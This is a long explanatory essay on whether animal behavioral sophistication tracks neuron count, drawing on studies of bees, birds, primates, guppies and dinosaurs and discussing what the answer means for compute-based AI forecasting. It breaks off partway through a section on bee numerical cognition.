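# Does behavioral sophistication scale with neuron count, and what does the answer imply for AI forecasting?

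## Neurons, synapses and the forecasting question

One of the oldest questions in comparative neuroscience, the study of how nervous systems differ between species, is whether animals with more neurons, or nerve cells, behave in more sophisticated ways. For a long time, researchers mostly had to rely on the size and weight of brains. Since 2005, a quick laboratory method has let them count the cells instead, which makes the question easier to state precisely but hardly easier to answer. The answer also matters to some forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI), who use brain size to estimate how much computation a machine will need to do what an animal or a person does.

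Honeybees complicate the idea that behavioral sophistication scales with neuron count. A worker's brain takes up about a cubic millimeter and, according to Pfeffer and Wolf's *Arthropod spatial cognition* (2020), contains about 810,000 neurons. The usual estimate for a human is 86 billion. Yet bees navigate to and from feeding places several kilometers away, tell their nest mates where the food is, and learn rules based on abstract qualities such as symmetry. Pfeffer and Wolf consider them cognitively comparable to some of the less sophisticated fish and reptiles, though not to primates or crows. Even a guppy has about four million neurons.

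A neuron collects signals through branching fibers and, when they add up to enough, sends a pulse down another fiber. The pulse reaches the next neuron at a synapse, usually a tiny gap that a chemical messenger crosses. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with experience, and most neuroscientists think this is the main way brains learn. In vertebrates, much of the learning and combining of information happens in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that includes the mammalian cortex. Birds have a pallium too, though it lacks the cortex's layers, as Herculano-Houzel points out in *Embodied (Embrained?) Cognitive Evolution, at Last!* Insects have no pallium, and a bee's nearest counterpart is its mushroom bodies, a pair of structures that combine sensory signals and store learned associations. In a worker bee, they contain about 340,000 neurons.

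### Counting neurons

Neuron counts for large brains are estimates. In the older technique, an anatomist cuts the brain into hundreds or thousands of thin sections, counts the neurons inside small boxes spaced through them, and scales up. If the boxes cover a thousandth of the tissue and contain 850 neurons, the brain has about 850,000. The work is slow, and the estimate depends on where the boxes fall because neuron density varies across the brain.

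Isotropic fractionation, which Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent introduced in 2005, avoids this unevenness by turning brain tissue into a uniform suspension of cell nuclei. Barrett and Godfrey (2026), in *Sex-and Male-Morph-Specific Variation in Brain Mass and Cell Number Scaling*, used it on a solitary desert bee, *Centris pallida*. They dissected out the optic lobes, which process vision, and the central brain, and ground each in a glass homogenizer with detergent, which breaks up the cells but leaves their nuclei whole. They added a dye that glows when it binds to DNA, counted the nuclei in twelve small samples under a microscope, and scaled the average up to the full volume. They estimated that females have 1.44 million brain cells, about two thirds of them in the optic lobes. The estimate relies on each cell having one nucleus, and it includes all brain cells, not only neurons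 but also supporting cells called glia. Counting neurons separately requires another stain, which binds to a protein found only in neurons.

The soup method counts nuclei, so it would miss nearly all the neurons in the brain of an adult *Megaphragma*, a parasitic wasp about a quarter of a millimeter long. Polilov (2017), in *Anatomy of adult Megaphragma*, found some 7,000 nuclei in the central nervous system of the pupa, 4,500 of them in the brain, but only 320 in the adult of one species, 254 of them in the brain. Late in development, most of the neurons lose their nuclei and cell bodies, which saves room in the head, and only the fibers remain. Polilov, Hakimi and Makarova (2023), in *Extremely small wasps independently lost the nuclei in the brain neurons*, found the same loss in a second wasp family. They infer from the insects' complex behavior and movement that the neurons still work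 without nuclei, but how well they work is an open question.

The most complete method is to map the brain's wiring as a connectome. Researchers photograph a brain slice by slice in an electron microscope, software traces each neuron from one image to the next, and people correct the tracing. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps the 139,255 neurons of a female fruit fly's brain. Software detected about 130 million synapses in the whole brain, of which 54.5 million join two of the reconstructed neurons. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, September 2026) maps a male fly's brain and nerve cord together. The count in the 2025 preprint was 166,691 neurons. The map took the equivalent of 44 years of human labor, according to *First complete connectome of male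 fly central nervous system*, an announcement from MRC LMB, one of the laboratories involved. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, call it the largest brain map to date. A human brain has about half a million times as many neurons as this map.

The methods do not agree very well. Raji and Potter (2021), in *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains*, combined the soup with a stain for neurons and got 199,380 for the fruit fly, give or take 3,400. That is 43% more than the count from the female wiring map, and more than the male map's count for the brain and nerve cord combined. Honeybee estimates also vary. Godfrey, Swartzlander and Gronenberg (2021), in *Allometric analysis of brain cell number in Hymenoptera*, reported about 613,000 from the soup. An older estimate from sections was about 850,000, and other writers give 960,000. Herculano-Houzel puts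 the typical scatter of direct neuron counts at about 5%, which may well be right for repeated counts in one laboratory but does not cover the differences between methods.

The human figure of 86 billion neurons is also less certain than its fame suggests. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a 2009 study of four brains, all from men between 50 and 71. The standard deviation was 8.1 billion, so with only four brains, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 73 to 99 billion. A later study used the same method on the brains of five women aged 71 to 84 and found an average of 67 billion, with a range of 61 to 73 billion. Goriely considered age, sex, brain weight and laboratory error but found no clear explanation for the difference. Counts for the cortex alone also vary widely. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, lists three studies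 with averages of 16.5, 21 and 10.2 billion, and in each of them some people had at least twice as many cortical neurons as others.

Synapse totals for large brains are even less certain, because researchers get them by multiplication. The formula in *On human nanoscale synaptome* is half the number of neurons times the average number of synapses per neuron. It uses half because every synapse belongs to two neurons. A common human total of 150 trillion implies an average of roughly 3,500 synapses per neuron, and an average of 7,000 would double that total.

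| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nematode (*C. elegans*) | 302 | about 7,500 | Wiring map of the whole nervous system |
| Parasitic wasp (*Megaphragma*) | about 4,500 brain nuclei in the pupa, 254 in the adult | no count | Nuclei in sections, not only those of neurons |
| Fruit fly (female brain) | 139,255 | 54.5 million | Wiring map; the soup method gives 199,380 neurons |
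| Honeybee (worker) | 613,000 to 960,000 | about 1 billion | Neurons from samples; synapses a rough estimate |
| Mouse | 71 million | about 1 trillion | Neurons from the soup method; synapses a rough estimate |
| Raven | 2.2 billion | no count | Soup method |
| Rhesus macaque | 6.4 billion | no count | Soup method |
| Human | 86 billion (average plausibly 61 to 99 billion) | about 150 trillion | Soup method, nine brains; synapses by multiplication |

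Only the nematode and the fly have nearly complete counts. Jumping spiders are omitted because the usual figure for them is less reliable than any of these.

This uncertainty matters little for the comparison between bee and human. Humans have about 106,000 times as many neurons as bees (86 billion versus 810,000), a difference of five orders of magnitude. The ratio is 64,000 using the lowest human figure and the highest bee figure, and 161,000 using the opposite pairing. The rough synapse totals differ by a factor of about 150,000. The uncertainty starts to matter when two animals have similar neuron counts, as with the raven and the macaque, whose counts differ by a factor of three.

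### What "size" and "sophistication" mean

"Brain size" can mean a brain's mass, its number of neurons, or its number of synapses, and these measures can differ widely. A human brain has more than a million times the mass of a bee's but only about 100,000 times the neurons. Pfeffer and Wolf attribute the difference to the longer fibers that a big brain needs and the extra glia that go with them. The brain of the California sea hare, a giant slug, is much larger than an entire fruit fly but has only 18,000 neurons (Stolte, *'Bug Brain Soup' Expands Menu for Scientists Studying Animal Brains*, 2021). Mass is a poor guide to neuron count even within one species. Of the five women's brains that Goriely discusses, the lightest, at 1,014 grams, had 72 billion neurons, and the heaviest, at 1,403 grams, had 63 billion.

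Neuron count is a better measure, but it also matters where the neurons are. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human total, and found 97.5% of them in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. Pfeffer and Wolf note that a larger animal also needs more neurons just to run its body, because it has more muscle and more sensory surface. One response is to subtract those neurons and treat the rest as spare processing capacity, but Pfeffer and Wolf call this speculative. Herculano-Houzel objects to the older, cruder practice of correcting for body mass because it adds noise and overrates small-bodied species.

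Synapse number is arguably the most relevant quantity, because learning changes synapses, but researchers know the least about it. It does not simply track the other two. Dorkenwald and colleagues found 7.4 synapses per cubic micrometer in the fly brain, compared with less than one in mammalian cortex, yet the fly has fewer synapses per neuron than a human does.

Behavioral sophistication is less well defined than neuron count. Logan, Avin and colleagues argue in *Beyond Brain Size* that biologists have not defined terms like "complex cognition" and "behavioral flexibility" well enough to test them. They see no clear answer to whether a behavior is complex because it engages more neurons or because the animal can change it. It helps to distinguish how many different things an animal does, how well it performs a difficult task, and how it copes with unfamiliar situations.

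Animals with very small brains can have a surprisingly large number of distinct behaviors. The tiny wasp *Megaphragma* flies, mates and finds hosts for its eggs, and a list of its behaviors might not be much shorter than that of a far larger wasp. Success at a hard task is a separate measure, and small-brained animals can do well on it too. The desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis* forages across salt pans with almost no landmarks and gets home by path integration, keeping a running total of the directions and distances it has walked. Few people could do this unaided. But an animal may be superb at solving one problem that its ancestors faced for millions of years and still be unable to apply that solution to anything else.

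Most people mean flexibility when they call an animal clever, and it is the hardest to show. The usual evidence is a transfer test, in which the experimenter trains an animal to follow a rule with one set of objects, swaps them for new ones, and checks whether it still follows the rule. Failure proves less than success, because a species may fail only because it had the wrong upbringing for the test or no interest in the reward. Herculano-Houzel separates biological capability, which may depend on the number of neurons, from actual ability, which also depends on what the individual has had the chance to learn. Two animals with the same number of neurons can therefore perform very differently.

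### FLOP, parameters and forecasts

AI researchers measure the size of an artificial neural network in parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. In the simplest networks, each unit multiplies every incoming signal by a parameter and adds up the results. A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one such multiplication or addition, so each parameter requires about two FLOP every time the network handles an input. (Networks that apply the same parameters at many places in an image need more.) A simple network with a billion parameters needs about two billion FLOP per input. To run it a hundred times a second, a computer needs a speed of about 200 billion FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

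Training takes much more. To work out how to adjust each parameter costs about four FLOP on top of the original two, and the computer repeats this for every training example:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training examples

Training a model with a billion parameters on ten billion examples takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Writers often compare parameters with synapses, since both set how strongly one unit affects another and both change with learning. The comparison is loose, because a synapse is a living structure with its own chemistry and timing, while a parameter is one number.

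Neuron counts matter to forecasters because, until someone builds a machine with a given ability, a brain that has the ability is the only working example to measure. If capability follows size, a forecaster can convert a brain's neurons and synapses into FLOP/s (researchers dispute how) and ask when computers of that power will be affordable, along with the much larger total computation needed for training. The bee gives forecasters reason to doubt that capability does follow size. When an animal with a hundred-thousandth of the human neuron count manages a task that researchers thought needed a large brain, either the task needs less computation than they thought or performance depends heavily on something other than size. Logan and colleagues have a similar doubt about machines, because more hardware may well improve a program that plays the board game Go, but a better learning algorithm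 may improve it more on the hardware it already has.

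## The case that neuron number sets intelligence

The best evidence that neuron number matters comes from vertebrates, and Herculano-Houzel, who co-invented the soup method, has pressed the case hardest. She argues that brain mass misleads because different groups of animals fit very different numbers of neurons into a gram of brain. If researchers instead count neurons, specifically in the pallium rather than the whole brain, the species that do well in cognitive experiments tend to have high counts.

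Elephants show why the location of neurons matters, because nearly all of theirs are in the cerebellum. An elephant's cortex is about twice the size of a human's but has fewer neurons, as Güntürkün, Ströckens and colleagues note in *Apes, feathered apes, and pigeons* (2017). Humans therefore rank above elephants on Herculano-Houzel's measure.

The modest version of her claim is that extra forebrain neurons help, other things being equal, and even her critics mostly accept that. The bold version is that animals with similar numbers of forebrain neurons should have similar cognitive abilities, even if their brains are built quite differently. Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues (2025) read her work on dinosaurs this way in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*. A forecaster inferring a machine's abilities from its size needs something close to the bold version.

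### Clever birds with small brains

Crows and parrots make tools, plan for future needs and work out cause and effect, all of which researchers once thought only primates could do. Yet a macaw's brain is only the size of an unshelled walnut, while a macaque's is about the size of a lemon. According to Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to the term 'bird brain'* (2016), a detailed study of pigeon brains had found an organization quite similar to that of primates. This counts against one explanation for the birds' abilities, that their brains are wired in a completely different way.

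Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues (2016), in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, offered a simpler explanation. Their team, which included Herculano-Houzel, dissected the brains of 28 bird species into regions and used the soup method on each. They found that parrots and songbirds (a group that includes crows) have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass, and a larger share of those neurons is in the pallium. Güntürkün and colleagues give the share as 55% in parrots and 61% in songbirds, compared with about 19% in primates. A rook's brain is roughly the same size as a marmoset's but has more than three times as many pallial neurons. The macaw has more forebrain neurons than the macaque.

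Birds can pack their neurons densely because most of them stay small. Neuroanatomists used to assume that neurons had to get bigger as brains grew, to connect over longer distances. Herculano-Houzel told Vanderbilt University that most bird neurons connect only to their neighbors and only a small percentage grow large enough to reach far. She concluded that birds may get much more "cognitive power" per pound of brain than mammals do, but acknowledged that the link between neuron count and intelligence was not yet firmly established. In Scientific American's *Bird Brains Have as Many Neurons as Some Primates*, the neurobiologist Erich Jarvis, who took no part in the study, considered the work a conceptual breakthrough but said nobody had yet proved that the densely packed neurons affect intelligence.

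Neuron counts explain why a raven might outperform a marmoset, but they explain less well how ravens compare with apes. Güntürkün and colleagues put the raven's pallium at 1.2 billion neurons, that of the kea, a New Zealand parrot, at 1.28 billion, and the chimpanzee's at 7.4 billion. If similar counts should mean similar abilities, chimpanzees should outperform both birds, since they have about six times as many pallial neurons. Yet crows and parrots match apes in most experiments that have tested both.

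Pigeons pose the opposite problem, because they do well on some tests with only about a seventeenth as many pallial neurons as ravens. Güntürkün and colleagues reviewed five areas of cognition in which researchers had tested pigeons, crows and primates with similar procedures. In a test of short-term memory, the animal sees an array of colored squares and then has to pick the one that has changed color. Pigeons did slightly better than monkeys after extensive training. Pigeons also learned to tell four-letter English words from gibberish, and like monkeys they could classify words they had never seen. They matched monkeys at putting quantities in order.

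Pigeons fell short in the other two areas. Chimpanzees, orangutans and at least some magpies use a mirror to find a mark on their own bodies without training. Pigeons can learn to peck at such a mark for food, but they do not go on to use mirrors for themselves, as trained monkeys do. The evidence on tracking hidden objects comes from ring doves, close relatives of pigeons. They can find an object after it disappears, but they tend to look where they last found it, even if they have just watched someone hide it elsewhere.

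Güntürkün and colleagues conclude that neuron number is a poor predictor of what an animal can eventually learn to do but a better predictor of how fast it learns. Pigeons needed far more trials than monkeys on the quantity task. They also need more examples than crows to learn an abstract rule, and they have trouble applying what they learn to new kinds of stimuli. The review covers only a few heavily trained species, so it cannot establish a general law, but it suggests that a pass-or-fail test may miss most of what extra neurons are good for.

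### Two birds and two monkeys

A cleaner test of the bold version would match a bird and a primate on neuron count and compare their behavior. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, attempted this in *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019). The researchers paired a squirrel monkey (3.2 billion neurons) with a blue-and-yellow macaw (3.1 billion), and an owl monkey (1.5 billion) with a grey parrot (1.6 billion). They searched journals for reports of how these animals and their close relatives behave in the wild, wrote summaries that hid as far as possible which animals were birds, and asked people to rate how cognitively complex the behavior was.

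The summary lists 83 participants, which seems to include 77 online workers, after the researchers excluded those who misunderstood the task, and a pilot panel of six that included the survey's author. Participants thought tool use was the most informative category, and in that category the squirrel monkey and the macaw outscored the other two animals by more than 3.5 points (the pilot used a ten-point scale). When the researchers weighted the categories by participants' importance ratings, the two animals with more neurons scored higher overall. Neither birds nor primates had a consistent advantage.

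The other categories gave mixed results. The owl monkey scored 1.5 points higher than the macaw on navigation and choice of shelter, despite having half as many neurons. On social behavior the birds did slightly better than the primates, and on care of young the three animals with enough data to rate did not differ significantly. So the overall result depends heavily on tool use, and those scores depend on the researchers finding no reports of owl monkeys or grey parrots using tools in the wild. But grey parrots do use tools in captivity, both species are warier of unfamiliar objects, and field biologists have studied both much less than squirrel monkeys.

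AI Impacts acknowledges most of the survey's limitations. The raters were not experts, and nobody has checked the method against animals whose ranking is better established. The researchers also matched the animals on neurons in the whole brain, whereas Herculano-Houzel's thesis concerns neurons in the pallium. Parrots have a much larger share of their neurons there, so if her thesis is right, each bird should have been rated above the monkey it was paired with. The participants did not rate the birds higher overall. With four animals and such noisy ratings, this result hardly refutes her thesis, but the survey is weak support for it at best.

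### Counting inventions

Four species are too few to show a trend, but adding species creates another statistical problem. Suppose a researcher plots ten species of crow and ten of pigeon. The crows have more pallial neurons and do better on some test, so a line through the twenty points slopes upward. But the crows all inherited their large pallium from a common ancestor, and may have inherited their skill from it too. If both traits arose once, in that ancestor, the twenty points show only one case of the traits appearing together. Any other trait that crows share and pigeons lack would also correlate with the test scores.

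Shared ancestry is an unresolved problem for Herculano-Houzel's thesis. In one comparison of primates and birds, animals with more pallial neurons did better on a detour test, which requires an animal to reach around a barrier instead of straight at the food behind it. Sol, Olkowicz and colleagues (2022), in *Neuron numbers link innovativeness with both absolute and relative brain size*, point out that the comparison did not rule out shared ancestry as the explanation.

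The usual remedy is to build the family tree into the statistics. Ordinary regression treats each species' distance from the line as independent of every other's. The phylogenetic version, which Gardner, Baker and colleagues set out in *Phylogenetically informed predictions outperform predictive equations in real and simulated data* (2025), adds a matrix V that records how much evolutionary history each pair of species shares. It estimates the line's slope and intercept as

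(XᵀV⁻¹X)⁻¹XᵀV⁻¹Y

where X holds the predictor, such as neuron counts, and Y holds the outcome, such as test scores. If the species shared no history, V would have no effect and the formula would reduce to ordinary regression. Otherwise, a group of close relatives that all lie above the line counts for less than the same number of unrelated species would. In practice, a slope tends to survive the correction if the two traits have changed together many times, on separate branches of the tree.

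Sol and colleagues applied this kind of correction to 111 bird species with measured neuron counts. They used innovation in the wild as their measure of intelligence, drawing on a database of more than 4,400 published reports. Its compilers had searched the short notes of 204 ornithology journals from 1960 to 2020 for birds that ate something new or found a new way of getting food, and included a case if the observer called it "novel", "unusual" or something similar. Well-studied birds collect more reports, so Sol and colleagues adjusted for the number of papers on each species, as well as its geographic range, its migration habits and whether it lives in cities or on islands. They excluded owls from this analysis because few people see what owls do at night, which left 99 species.

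Birds with more neurons innovated more, especially in technique, and the relationship held after correcting for how closely the species are related. The number of neurons in the pallium, and to a lesser extent in the cerebellum, predicted innovation better than the number in the brainstem, which is less directly involved in cognition. If neuron counts predicted innovation only because they correlate with some general feature of large animals, the brainstem count should have predicted it about as well.

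Birds with more neurons than expected for their body mass were also more innovative, so Sol and colleagues' result does not favor absolute numbers alone. Earlier work on birds had found that innovation tracked brain size relative to the body rather than absolute brain size. According to *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission*, that was because ostriches, emus and turkeys have large brains but poor cognitive skills. Sol and colleagues reconcile the two measures by comparing lineages. In parrots and crows, the number of pallial neurons rises faster with body size than in other groups, which makes their brains large by both measures. Their chicks also spend longer developing after they hatch, which may be when the extra neurons form.

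It is hard to say how much of this is due to neuron number. In the same birds, absolute and relative brain size together account for about 80% of the variation in pallial neuron number, so some other property of large brains could produce much the same pattern. Innovation is also only one kind of intelligence. *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* reports laboratory tests on 203 birds from 15 species of the order that includes songbirds. Species with larger brains were better at getting food out of puzzles and innovated more in the wild. But brain size had no relationship with how well they learned associations, adapted when the experimenter reversed a rule, or showed self-control. Those are standard measures of flexibility, and self-control is what the detour test is supposed to measure. The study measured brain size rather than neuron counts, but the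 two are so closely related in birds that the result casts doubt on the idea that neuron number sets intelligence in general.

### Differences within a species

A comparison across species can only show that traits go together, even with a perfect family tree. An experiment would change the number of neurons and measure the effect on behavior, and selective breeding comes close. Researchers bred guppies for large or small brains relative to their bodies over five generations, with three separate lines in each direction. *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes* (Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues, 2019) reports neuron counts for 53 females from these lines. The large-brained fish had brains about 15.4% heavier, with 11.9% more neurons. Neuron density was similar in both groups, and the large-brained fish also had more neurons in the telencephalon, the part of the forebrain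 that contains the pallium.

In earlier experiments, the large-brained lines were better at learning about numbers, finding their way through mazes, choosing mates, avoiding predators and relearning a task after its rule changed. Their eyesight was no sharper, so better vision does not seem to explain their advantage. Marhounová and colleagues propose that the extra neurons are responsible.

This is probably the best evidence for the modest version of the thesis, since the fish belong to one species and differ mainly in brain size. But it does not separate the effect of neuron number from that of other brain differences. The breeders selected for brain mass, so whatever else grows with a brain will have grown too, including non-neuronal cells, which were significantly more numerous in the telencephalon of the large-brained fish. The behavioral results also came from other experiments on the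 same lines, not from the 53 fish whose neurons the team counted. Brain mass explained only 47% of the variation in neuron number among individuals, so testing fish and then counting their neurons could show whether the cleverest ones have the most neurons or just the biggest brains.

Other species offer less support. Caspar and colleagues cite a study of laboratory mice that did not find better cognitive performance in animals with more neurons. They report evidence of a moderate effect in humans, but the evidence relies on indirect estimates of neuron number, and the effect differs markedly between the sexes. Marhounová and colleagues note that brain mass is a much weaker guide to neuron number in laboratory mice than in their guppies. They suspect that captive mice face little pressure to be clever, which lets neuron density vary from one animal to the next. That might explain why brain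 mass is a poor guide in mice, but not why the mice with more neurons did no better.

### Packing and conduction speed

The biologists Ursula Dicke and Gerhard Roth agree that neuron number matters but do not think it is enough. As Marhounová and colleagues summarize their view, a brain's capacity to process information also depends on how many connections its neurons have, how closely they are packed, and how fast signals travel along their fibers. Density and speed matter because they affect how long signals take to arrive. A signal that travels one meter per second needs ten milliseconds to cross a centimeter of brain. Packing the neurons into half the distance, or doubling the signal's speed, would cut that to five. A task that requires many exchanges between distant regions would save time on each one.

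*Bird brains*, a commentary on the 2016 counts, suggests that small, densely packed neurons could let birds process information faster, which may help explain how a raven with a sixth of a chimpanzee's pallial neurons keeps up with it. The evidence for this is thin. Among the birds that Sol and colleagues studied, innovation fell as neuron density rose. That may be because bigger brains tend to be less dense, so the benefit of more neurons could hide a benefit of closer packing. Density clearly is not enough on its own, since guppies pack their neurons about twice as densely as the densest bird brains on record and are not known for ape-like intelligence.

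### How clever was *Tyrannosaurus*?

In 2023 Herculano-Houzel applied her thesis to dinosaurs, whose neurons can't be counted directly because their brains have not survived. Their skulls preserve the cavity that held the brain, and researchers can measure a cast of it, called an endocast. To infer intelligence from an endocast, researchers must estimate how much of the cavity the brain filled and how many neurons it had per gram, then judge what an animal with that many neurons could do.

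The density is the hardest part to estimate, because *Tyrannosaurus rex* is related to both birds and reptiles, and reptiles have far fewer neurons per gram. According to Science News Explores' *Just how brainy was a T. rex?*, she worked out how brain size relates to body mass in some 30 dinosaurs. She found that theropods, the mostly two-legged group that includes *T. rex* and gave rise to birds, looked more like early-branching birds than like reptiles, so she used the neuron densities of birds. That gave *T. rex* over 3 billion neurons, more than a baboon, according to Popular Science's *T. rex was probably about as intelligent as a crocodile*. She inferred "macaque- or baboon-like cognition" (quoted in ScienceAlert) and suggested that the animal was capable of making tools and building a culture.

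So many scientists wanted to object that they wrote a joint reply, Caspar and colleagues (2024). The neurobiologist Doug Wylie, whose laboratory contributed to it, recalls in the University of Alberta's *T. rex about as smart as your average crocodile* (2024) that when he first opened an alligator's skull, he wondered where the brain was. The brain fills only 31% to 42% of the cavity in living crocodilians, and Caspar and colleagues assumed something similar for *T. rex*. They also used the neuron densities of reptiles, and argued that a seven-ton animal needs a great many neurons just to run its body, which would leave few for tools and culture.

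Gardner and colleagues later reworked the estimate, and their equations make it possible to see which assumption matters most. If m is brain mass in grams and N is the number of neurons in the telencephalon, their ordinary regressions come to

birds: log₁₀ N = 7.77 + 0.93 log₁₀ m

reptiles: log₁₀ N = 7.25 + 0.80 log₁₀ m

If the brain filled 31% of the cavity, their figures imply that it weighed about 110 grams. The reptile equation then gives roughly 770 million neurons, and the bird equation gives between 4 and 5 billion. Assuming that the brain filled 42% of the cavity would raise the reptile estimate by only about a quarter, whereas switching to the bird equation raises it about sixfold, and the fossils do not show which equation applies. Gardner and colleagues add that using the bird equation involves an extreme extrapolation, because a *T. rex* lies well outside the range of living birds.

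They prefer the reptile relationship, but with a phylogenetic regression to account for the family tree, which lowers the estimate to about 422 million neurons. Accounting for the position of *T. rex* on the tree, as well as those of living species, lowers it again to about 378 million, less than a third of a raven's pallial count. But the 95% interval runs from roughly 100 million to 1.3 billion, because *T. rex* sits at the end of a very long branch with no close living relatives. At the bottom of that range it would have had not many more neurons than a pigeon, and at the top about as many as a raven.

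VocabFire's *Scientists Argue over Intelligence of T. Rex* (2024) reports that Herculano-Houzel has stood by her study. In *T. rex cognition was T. rex-like*, Jensen, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) found her view of cognition somewhat reductive and disputed both sides' methods of estimating neuron numbers. But they defended the principle behind her work, arguing that the number of neurons in a dinosaur's forebrain would be informative if anyone could count them. They also thought the debate had neglected warm-bloodedness. They favor the hypothesis that warm-blooded animals need so much food that they evolved better ways of finding it, along with larger, denser brains.

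Caspar and colleagues replied in December 2025. They see no reliable sign in the fossil record that brains grew when animals became warm-blooded. Theropods were probably warm-blooded from the Triassic onward, yet some lineages still had small, reptile-like brains about 150 million years later. They deny dismissing neuron counts but argue that the correlation with cognition is too noisy to support inferences about what an extinct animal could do. Jensen and colleagues had cited 16 articles as evidence of a close link, but Caspar and colleagues point out that none of them examined neuron counts directly. The only study they know of that combines measured counts with phylogenetic statistics is by Sol and colleagues. They fault another analysis, by Barron and Mourmourakis, for reconstructing many of its counts.

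The most interesting evidence from Caspar and colleagues concerns body size. Herculano-Houzel has argued that body mass is a poor guide to the number of forebrain neurons, and across distant groups she is right, since a crow has vastly more than a lizard of the same weight. Within groups, however, Caspar and colleagues found a much closer relationship. After correcting for ancestry, body mass explains 78% to 82% of the variation in forebrain neuron number among mammals and about 90% among primates. It explains 60% among birds, and about 88% among parrots and songbirds. Even humans and ravens have roughly the number expected for their group and body size. If *T. rex* had a lot of neurons, it might therefore have had them only because it was a very large theropod.

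The correlation with body mass considerably weakens the strong version of the thesis. If big animals have more forebrain neurons largely because they are big, then two species with the same count may use their neurons for very different things. But the correlation does not show that the additional neurons are useless for thinking, because it does not measure what they do. Larger animals may also benefit more from learning because they tend to live longer, as Sol and colleagues suggest. The percentages also come from logarithmic scales that span several powers of ten, on which a species can lie close to the line and still have twice as many neurons as the line predicts.

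Caspar and colleagues also withdrew their 2024 argument that whales have more cortical neurons than humans but no greater cognitive ability, which would have been a serious counterexample. A new count in the northern minke whale, by a team that included Herculano-Houzel, suggests that earlier studies may have greatly overestimated the number of neurons in whales' forebrains.

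## What bees can do with a million neurons

In experiments, bees have learned abstract rules, compared small numbers and picked up skills from one another. Anyone who thinks ability follows neuron number should expect little of a honeybee, which has fewer neurons than a guppy. Karl von Frisch, the zoologist who decoded the bees' dance, wrote in 1962 that a bee's brain was "not made for thinking" and that instinct governs most of what bees do. Martin Giurfa quotes the remark in *Cognitive neuroscience and miniature brains* (2025), a review of the many experiments that have since undermined it. Critics mostly accept that the bees passed these tests but dispute how they did it.

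The experiments work because a foraging bee keeps returning to a good source of sugar. A researcher lures a bee to the apparatus, marks her with a dot of paint and lets her carry the sugar home. She soon returns, so the researcher can test her dozens of times in a day.

### Rules that apply to new objects

Bees easily learn that a particular smell means food. They can also learn to solve a problem called negative patterning, in which smell A and smell B each bring sugar but the two together bring nothing. Simple associations cannot solve this problem, because a bee that just added up what it knew about A and B would respond most eagerly to the mixture.

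In a 2015 experiment that Giurfa's review describes, researchers injected an anesthetic into the mushroom bodies of harnessed bees and tried to teach them this problem. The bees failed, but they could still learn that A and B brought sugar while a mixture of two other smells did not, which requires only simple association. Bees injected with a harmless salt solution learned both. So only the harder kind of learning depends on the mushroom bodies.

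Learning a rule about how objects relate to each other is harder still, because the rule has to work for objects the animal has never seen. Giurfa and four colleagues published the classic test of this in 2001, and Giurfa (2021) describes it in *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees*. Each bee flew into a Y-shaped maze past a sample at the entrance, such as a blue disk. It then chose between two arms, one marked with blue and the other with yellow. Only the arm that matched the sample held sugar. The sample and the side with the sugar changed from visit to visit, so a bee could not succeed by always choosing blue or always turning left.

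One group of bees had 60 trials matching a sample color, and another had 60 matching a sample pattern of black-and-white stripes, either vertical or horizontal. When the researchers swapped the materials, the bees trained on colors chose the stripes that matched the sample, and the bees trained on stripes chose the matching color. Bees even transferred the rule between smells and colors. Other bees learned the opposite rule, to choose whatever differed from the sample, and could apply it to new stimuli too.

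Some critics attributed the matching to flower constancy, a forager's tendency to stick with one kind of flower as long as it provides food. Giurfa replies that flower constancy depends on having found food at that flower, and the sample in the maze never provided any. A stronger objection is that flower constancy can't explain how bees in the other half of the experiment learned to choose the stimulus that differed from the sample. The bees were experienced foragers, so they may have learned something useful in the field. But their first choices in some of these tasks were random, which suggests that they did not arrive with a preference for matching.

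Later experiments tested bees on more rules. Bees rewarded for choosing a target above a horizontal bar, and punished with bitter quinine for choosing one below it, then chose new targets above the bar. Bees have also learned to pick the odd one out of three colored disks, although Giurfa notes that they might have done so by telling one disk from two. In another experiment, bees learned two rules at once, one about position and one about choosing pairs of different images. Given a choice between a pattern that obeyed only the first rule and one that obeyed only the second, the bees showed no preference. Bees can also sort patterns by symmetry and photographs by type, but Giurfa concedes that sorting may be simpler than it looks, because pictures of the same type may activate the same detectors in the bee's visual system.

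An animal can pass a test of a rule without using the rule. In *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks*, MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues (2021) describe an example from their own laboratory. They trained bees to choose shapes by relative size, and the bees did well in training and on the final test. But the sequence of choices showed that partway through training, the bees had switched to repeating a choice if it had just been rewarded and changing it if it had not. The paper also cites a high-speed video study of honeybees solving a problem about spatial relations. The bees inspected the parts of each pattern in a stereotyped way, which reduced the problem to telling two sights apart.

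Neither example explains the transfer from colors to stripes, let alone to smells. Based on the evidence from 2001 or earlier, I think this makes the 2001 experiment hard to dismiss.

### Counting, zero and arithmetic

Experiments on number are more contentious, because a picture with more things in it usually differs in other ways too. The earliest experiments used landmarks. *Counting insects* (Skorupski, MaBouDi and colleagues, 2018) describes a field study in which researchers used radar to track bees looking for a feeder. Most bees went by the distance they had flown, but a clear minority searched near the landmark whose place in the sequence had previously marked the food. In a more controlled laboratory version, bees learned something like "search after the third landmark" and applied it even when the landmarks looked different, though they could not do this beyond four landmarks.

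Gross, Pahl and colleagues (2009), in *Number-Based Visual Generalisation in the Honeybee*, found a similar limit with a version of the matching test. Bees flew past a sample with two or three items, then had to choose the pattern with the same number. They succeeded even when the items had a new color, shape and arrangement. They sometimes failed with four items and did worse with more.

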